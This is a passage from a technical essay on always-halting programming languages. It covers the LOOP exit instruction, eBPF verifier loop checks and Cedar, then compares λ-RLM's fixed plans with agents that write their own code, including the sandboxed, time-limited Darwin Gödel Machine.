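This is fast only with lazy evaluation, which leaves an expression unevaluated until its value is needed. Under strict evaluation, System T's recursion operator computes `min n` before `min (n + 1)`, so it goes through all 1,000 rounds before examining the other input. Crolard and colleagues' theorem shows that no cleverer program avoids this, even if System T also has pairs and can subtract one in a single step.

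Turner listed the freedom to choose the order of evaluation among the advantages of total languages. Here, that choice determines whether evaluation takes two steps or a thousand.

In *Un algorithme primitif récursif pour la fonction Inf*, René David gives a program that computes the minimum of two numbers in time proportional to the smaller one, without using functions as values. The program recurses over lists of numbers as well as numbers. It refuted a conjecture of Colson's.

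### Leaving a loop early

There is a simpler remedy for languages like LOOP. Andary, Patrou and Valarcher (2010), in *A representation theorem for primitive recursive algorithms*, start from a version of LOOP that also has conditionals and can subtract one, and add an instruction, exit, that ends the program immediately. The following program, adapted from theirs, leaves the smaller of X and Y in R:

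```
R = X
T = Y
LOOP X
  T = T − 1
  if T = 0
    R = Y
    exit
END
```

If X holds 1,000 and Y holds 1, the program exits in the first round. If the values are swapped, the loop has only one round anyway. Without the exit instruction, the program would still give the right answer, but it would take 1,000 rounds in the first case.

Every program in the extended language still halts, since exit can only shorten a run, and a checker only has to recognize one more instruction. Exit also doesn't let the language compute any new functions, because one can replace it with an instruction that turns on a flag and make every other instruction run only if the flag is off. The new program computes the same function, but it still has to go through the remaining rounds without doing anything.

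The language gains speed. Andary and colleagues prove that LOOP with exit can implement an algorithm with at most a constant-factor slowdown if the algorithm computes a primitive recursive function and its number of steps is also a primitive recursive function of its inputs. Stein's algorithm can also run at its usual speed in this language.

One can see why by taking a LOOP program known to run longer than the algorithm and inserting one step of the algorithm after each of the LOOP program's instructions. The LOOP program serves only as a clock. The combined program exits when the algorithm finishes, without running the remaining LOOP instructions. The same change lets the simulation with ten nested loops stop when the original program does.

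Colson's slowdown therefore comes from how LOOP and strict System T handle recursion, not from the guarantee that programs halt. A designer can avoid it by choosing a better total language. But Blum's theorem applies to every total language that has checkable membership and can express finite tables.

### Loops in the Linux kernel

The theorems give little information about how much trouble a halting requirement causes working programmers. Linux provides some evidence, because its eBPF verifier has to keep endless loops out of the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a single loop could freeze the whole machine.

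In the original design, described in the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, the verifier first checked that a program had no loops. It then followed every possible path through the program, simulating each instruction and tracking what each register might hold. Programmers who wanted a loop had the compiler unroll it, which turns a loop of ten rounds into ten copies of its body. eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF* points out that this makes programs longer and works only if the compiler knows the number of rounds in advance.

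Since version 5.3, the Linux kernel's BPF verifier has accepted loops if it can show that they end, which it checks by simulating them one iteration at a time. It stops after a million instructions, so the verifier itself always halts, as a reader noted in LWN's *Comments on "Bounded loops in BPF for the 5.3 kernel"*.

This limit excludes some harmless programs. The length of a network packet is a 16-bit number, so a loop over the packet's contents may run up to 65,535 times. If the loop body has 20 instructions, the verifier would have to simulate 1.3 million instructions, so it rejects the program. eBPF Docs recommends scanning only the first part of the packet, such as the first 100 bytes, because this is usually enough. This change makes the program do less, rather than making it longer or slower.

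Later versions of the kernel provide loops that the verifier does not have to follow round by round. Version 5.17 introduced a function that runs a given piece of code up to 2^23 (about 8.4 million) times, and the kernel guarantees that it stops. The code can also end the loop early through its return value, so the function is much like LOOP with an exit instruction and an upper limit on the count. Version 6.4 added iterators, for which the verifier has to consider only two cases at each step, that the loop is over or that it has another item to process.

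Programmers have to rewrite ordinary loops to use these features. *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026) describes an analysis that would remove this need for many simple loops. It calculates how each register changes from one iteration to the next. If i starts at 0 and grows by one until it reaches 1,000, the verifier can treat i as an unknown number from 0 to 999 and check the loop body for all these values at once, so it visits the loop twice instead of 1,000 times.

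The method causes problems if another register changes irregularly. Because i now stands for a range of numbers, the verifier can no longer determine in which round the loop ends. It therefore checks an exit after every round, each with a different value in the irregular register, and may have to examine 1,000 continuations instead of one. Zingerman currently solves this by computing the number of rounds and counting them down, so the verifier again checks such loops round by round.

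Zingerman tested the new analysis on 6,705 programs, including some from Meta and from the networking project Cilium. Of the 382 that had taken the most work to verify, 89 now took less than half as much, and another 54 took 10% to 50% less. But the new version rejected 38 programs that the existing verifier accepts, and others became much harder to verify. For four versions of one program, verification work rose from at most 27,000 instructions to at least 144,000.

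These figures come from unfinished work, but they illustrate a risk for an improver that upgrades its own checker. A checker that is better on average may still reject the program that is currently running.

The many eBPF programs in use show that people can do useful work under a strict halting requirement. However, they mostly do jobs such as filtering packets, monitoring the system and scheduling tasks, which seldom need long computations. They are therefore weak evidence that anyone could write a whole improver this way.

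Cedar, Amazon's language for rules about who may access what, is even more restrictive. It has no loops or recursion, which is acceptable because an access rule is usually a combination of conditions. This restriction lets an analysis tool decide questions about every possible request, such as whether a rewritten set of rules grants exactly the same permissions as the old one. A similar check would be useful to an improver whenever it rewrites its own code, but no algorithm can perform it for all LOOP programs.

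General-purpose total languages are also feasible. In a student thesis, *Practical programming with total functions*, Voelker (2010) modified the main Haskell compiler to enforce rules like Turner's, and wrote a total standard library and a variety of example programs.

### Agents with fixed control flow

Designers of AI agents face a similar choice about how much code an agent may write for itself. One example is the recursive language model (RLM), a method for handling texts too long for a language model to read at once. An RLM stores the text as a variable in a programming environment. The model then writes code that searches the text, splits it up and calls the model again on the pieces. It keeps writing and running code until it marks the job as finished, so it is not guaranteed to stop.

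Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, replace the model's code with a small library of total operations that split a text, apply a function to every item on a list, filter a list or combine its items. In their system, λ-RLM, the model picks the type of task from a menu, and an ordinary program then supplies a plan for tasks of that type. In simplified form, the basic plan is:

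```
solve text = model text,                                      if text is short enough
           = combine (apply solve to each part of text),      otherwise
```

Roy and colleagues prove that λ-RLM always halts, assuming that the model halts on every short text and that all the other operations are total. The first assumption requires a cap on the length of the model's output. The rest of the argument is that λ-RLM splits each text into shorter parts, so the recursion is well-founded, with text length as the measure. The Y-combinator in the paper's title allows unrestricted recursion, so it contributes nothing to the guarantee.

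The number of calls to the model is also known before the run starts, at least for plans that process every part. If the system repeatedly halves a 128,000-token text until no part has more than 32,000 tokens, it makes four calls to process the parts and one to choose the type of task. Meyer and Ritchie mention a similar advantage of primitive recursive functions, saying that the complexity of such a function is "apparent from its definition or program".

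Roy and colleagues compared λ-RLM with an ordinary RLM, using nine language models on four kinds of task. The tasks were to find a passage in a long text, to gather information from all over it, to compare pairs of items in it, and to answer questions about a large body of code. This table shows which system was more accurate in each of the 36 combinations:

| Language models | λ-RLM more accurate | Ordinary RLM more accurate |
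|---|---|---|
| Weak | 12 | 0 |
| Medium | 11 | 1 |
| Strong | 6 | 6 |

λ-RLM was faster in all 36 and took about a quarter of the time on average. Its average accuracy was 45.5%, against 26.1% for the ordinary RLM. The difference was largest for comparing pairs, at 45.7% against 17.1%. On this task λ-RLM uses the model only to classify the items, and then forms the pairs with ordinary code. In a further test with one of the weak models, Roy and colleagues let the model write its own code again, and accuracy on the information-gathering task fell from 48.3% to 24.1%.

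The restriction made these agents faster and more accurate, the opposite of what Blum's and Colson's theorems might suggest. But guaranteed halting probably accounts for little of the improvement. According to the paper, model-written code may fail to run, crash, or call the model far more often than necessary. λ-RLM avoids these mistakes because people wrote its operations and plans with the types of task in mind. The experiment therefore compares human programmers with fairly weak AI programmers as much as it compares total code with unrestricted code.

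The seven cases where the ordinary RLM was more accurate support this reading. Six involved strong models, and four involved questions about code. On those questions, the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 62.1% when it wrote its own code and 55.7% with λ-RLM. Roy and colleagues attribute the gap to strategies that λ-RLM's library cannot express, such as reading the code several times and backtracking. Other models did better by dividing the code at the boundaries between files or functions.

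None of these strategies needs an unbounded loop, so a richer total language could express them all. The limit on λ-RLM was its small library.

Some of these differences may be due to chance, since there were only 23 questions about code and two runs of each configuration. Still, the advantage of fixed plans clearly shrinks as models get better at programming. All nine models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and an improver able to write good successors would presumably be a strong programmer.

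λ-RLM does not rewrite itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025, does, and it has no restriction on the language of its successors. It edits its own Python code, tests the new version on programming problems, and keeps working versions in an archive from which it can pick the starting point for its next change. Over one experiment, its score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

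The designers dealt with endless loops by running every version in an isolated environment with a time limit. If a new version hangs, it fails its tests and only that attempt is wasted, because the older versions are still in the archive. A version that passes its tests may still loop on a later problem, so the time limit has to stay for as long as the system runs.
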